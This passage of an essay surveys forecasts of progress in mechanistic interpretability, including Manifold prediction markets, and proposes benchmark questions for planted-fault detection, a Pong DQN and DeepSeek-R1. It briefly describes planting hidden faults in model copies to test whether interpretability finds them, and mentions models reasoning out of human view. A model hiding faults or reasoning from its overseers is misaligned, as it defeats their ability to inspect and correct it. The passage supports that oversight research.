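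Cheng accepts that interpretability helps find dangerous blind spots and build local causal understanding, so the arguments apply mainly to explanations of whole systems. If they are right, the Kaplan–Meier curve for those systems will never reach zero, but the data so far cannot show whether the lag is infinite or only very long.

### What forecasters have predicted

Only a few prediction markets have dealt with interpretability, and they are weak evidence. One has resolved on Manifold, a site where people bet mainly with play money. That market, *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), covered a list of research questions that Nanda published in December 2022. In July 2023, 12 of the 200 problems had any existing work listed against them. The market resolved at 14 per cent, or about 28 problems, counting work from before January 2025.

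Despite its title, the market counted problems that someone had worked on, even if the problems remained unsolved, so its result could overstate the number of solutions. It could also understate the amount of work if people didn't keep the list up to date. The result is therefore a poor guide to the pace of the field.

A much larger Manifold market, *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency*, was started by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and closes at the end of December 2026. It resolves yes if someone has found a useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to researchers in AI and cognitive science in 2006. It stood at 26 per cent in May 2026, and most of the uncertainty seems to be about what would count. The market's description excludes a study that located a fact about the Eiffel Tower inside a model, because early AI programs could represent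 such facts too. Commenters have proposed other candidates, including the way models represent the meanings of words by their relations to other words.

In the Manifold market *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?*, traders bet on how much of the model's internal workings researchers understand. The model counts as solved when researchers generally accept that they can reliably explain and predict its behaviour from its components. The market stood at 33 per cent in April 2026, though very few people had traded in it. It runs until 2055, 36 years after GPT-2's release.

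In Manifold's market *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* (2025), traders bet on whether a leading model with millions of users will reason in a form other than human language by the end of 2030, which would make the lag worse. Its creator's guiding principle is that people must be unable to follow the reasoning. The market put the probability at 70 per cent in February 2026, before the reports that newer models were doing more of their reasoning where people could not see it.

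### Three questions with clear answers

Better forecasts would need questions that specify the system, the test and the deadline. Anthropic's goal for 2027 could be turned into such a question. One team would plant a different hidden fault in each of 20 copies of a leading model and give another 20 copies some harmless extra training. The question would be whether, by 31 December 2027, a second team that can examine the models' internals will find at least 16 of the faults with no more than two false alarms. A third team would have the same number of hours but could only test the models' behaviour. It would have to find fewer faults than the second team for the result to be evidence that examining the internals helped.

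A different test suits the oldest small case, the Pong DQN. Will anyone publish, by 31 December 2028, a program written from an explanation of a particular Pong DQN that can replace that network's hidden layers? Over 100 games, the program's average score should stay within three points of the network's, both in the ordinary game and when the opponent stops moving. A program that simply played Pong well would fail, because it would also have to lose where the DQN loses. Success would suggest that the 13-year wait came from neglect, but failure would be harder to interpret because it could mean that nobody had tried.

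For reasoning models, the question is whether anyone will explain by the end of 2028 how DeepSeek-R1 solves hard mathematics problems. An explanation should count only if the parts it names keep at least 80 per cent of R1's accuracy on 100 competition problems published later, when the activity of all other parts is replaced. A team from another organisation should also confirm the result and correctly predict the effects of ten changes to those parts.

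The table allows a rough forecast for R1. The seven systems other than the grokking network have gone a combined 671 months, or about 56 years, without a mechanistic explanation of the whole system. When something has not happened in n years of observation, a common rule puts its yearly chance below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Here that limit is about 5 per cent a year, or roughly 10 per cent for R1 by the end of 2028. The rule assumes that the chance stays constant and that the systems are comparable. The chance would change if AI agents could do most of the tracing, and it is already doubtful that the systems are comparable, since few researchers are still trying to explain AlexNet.
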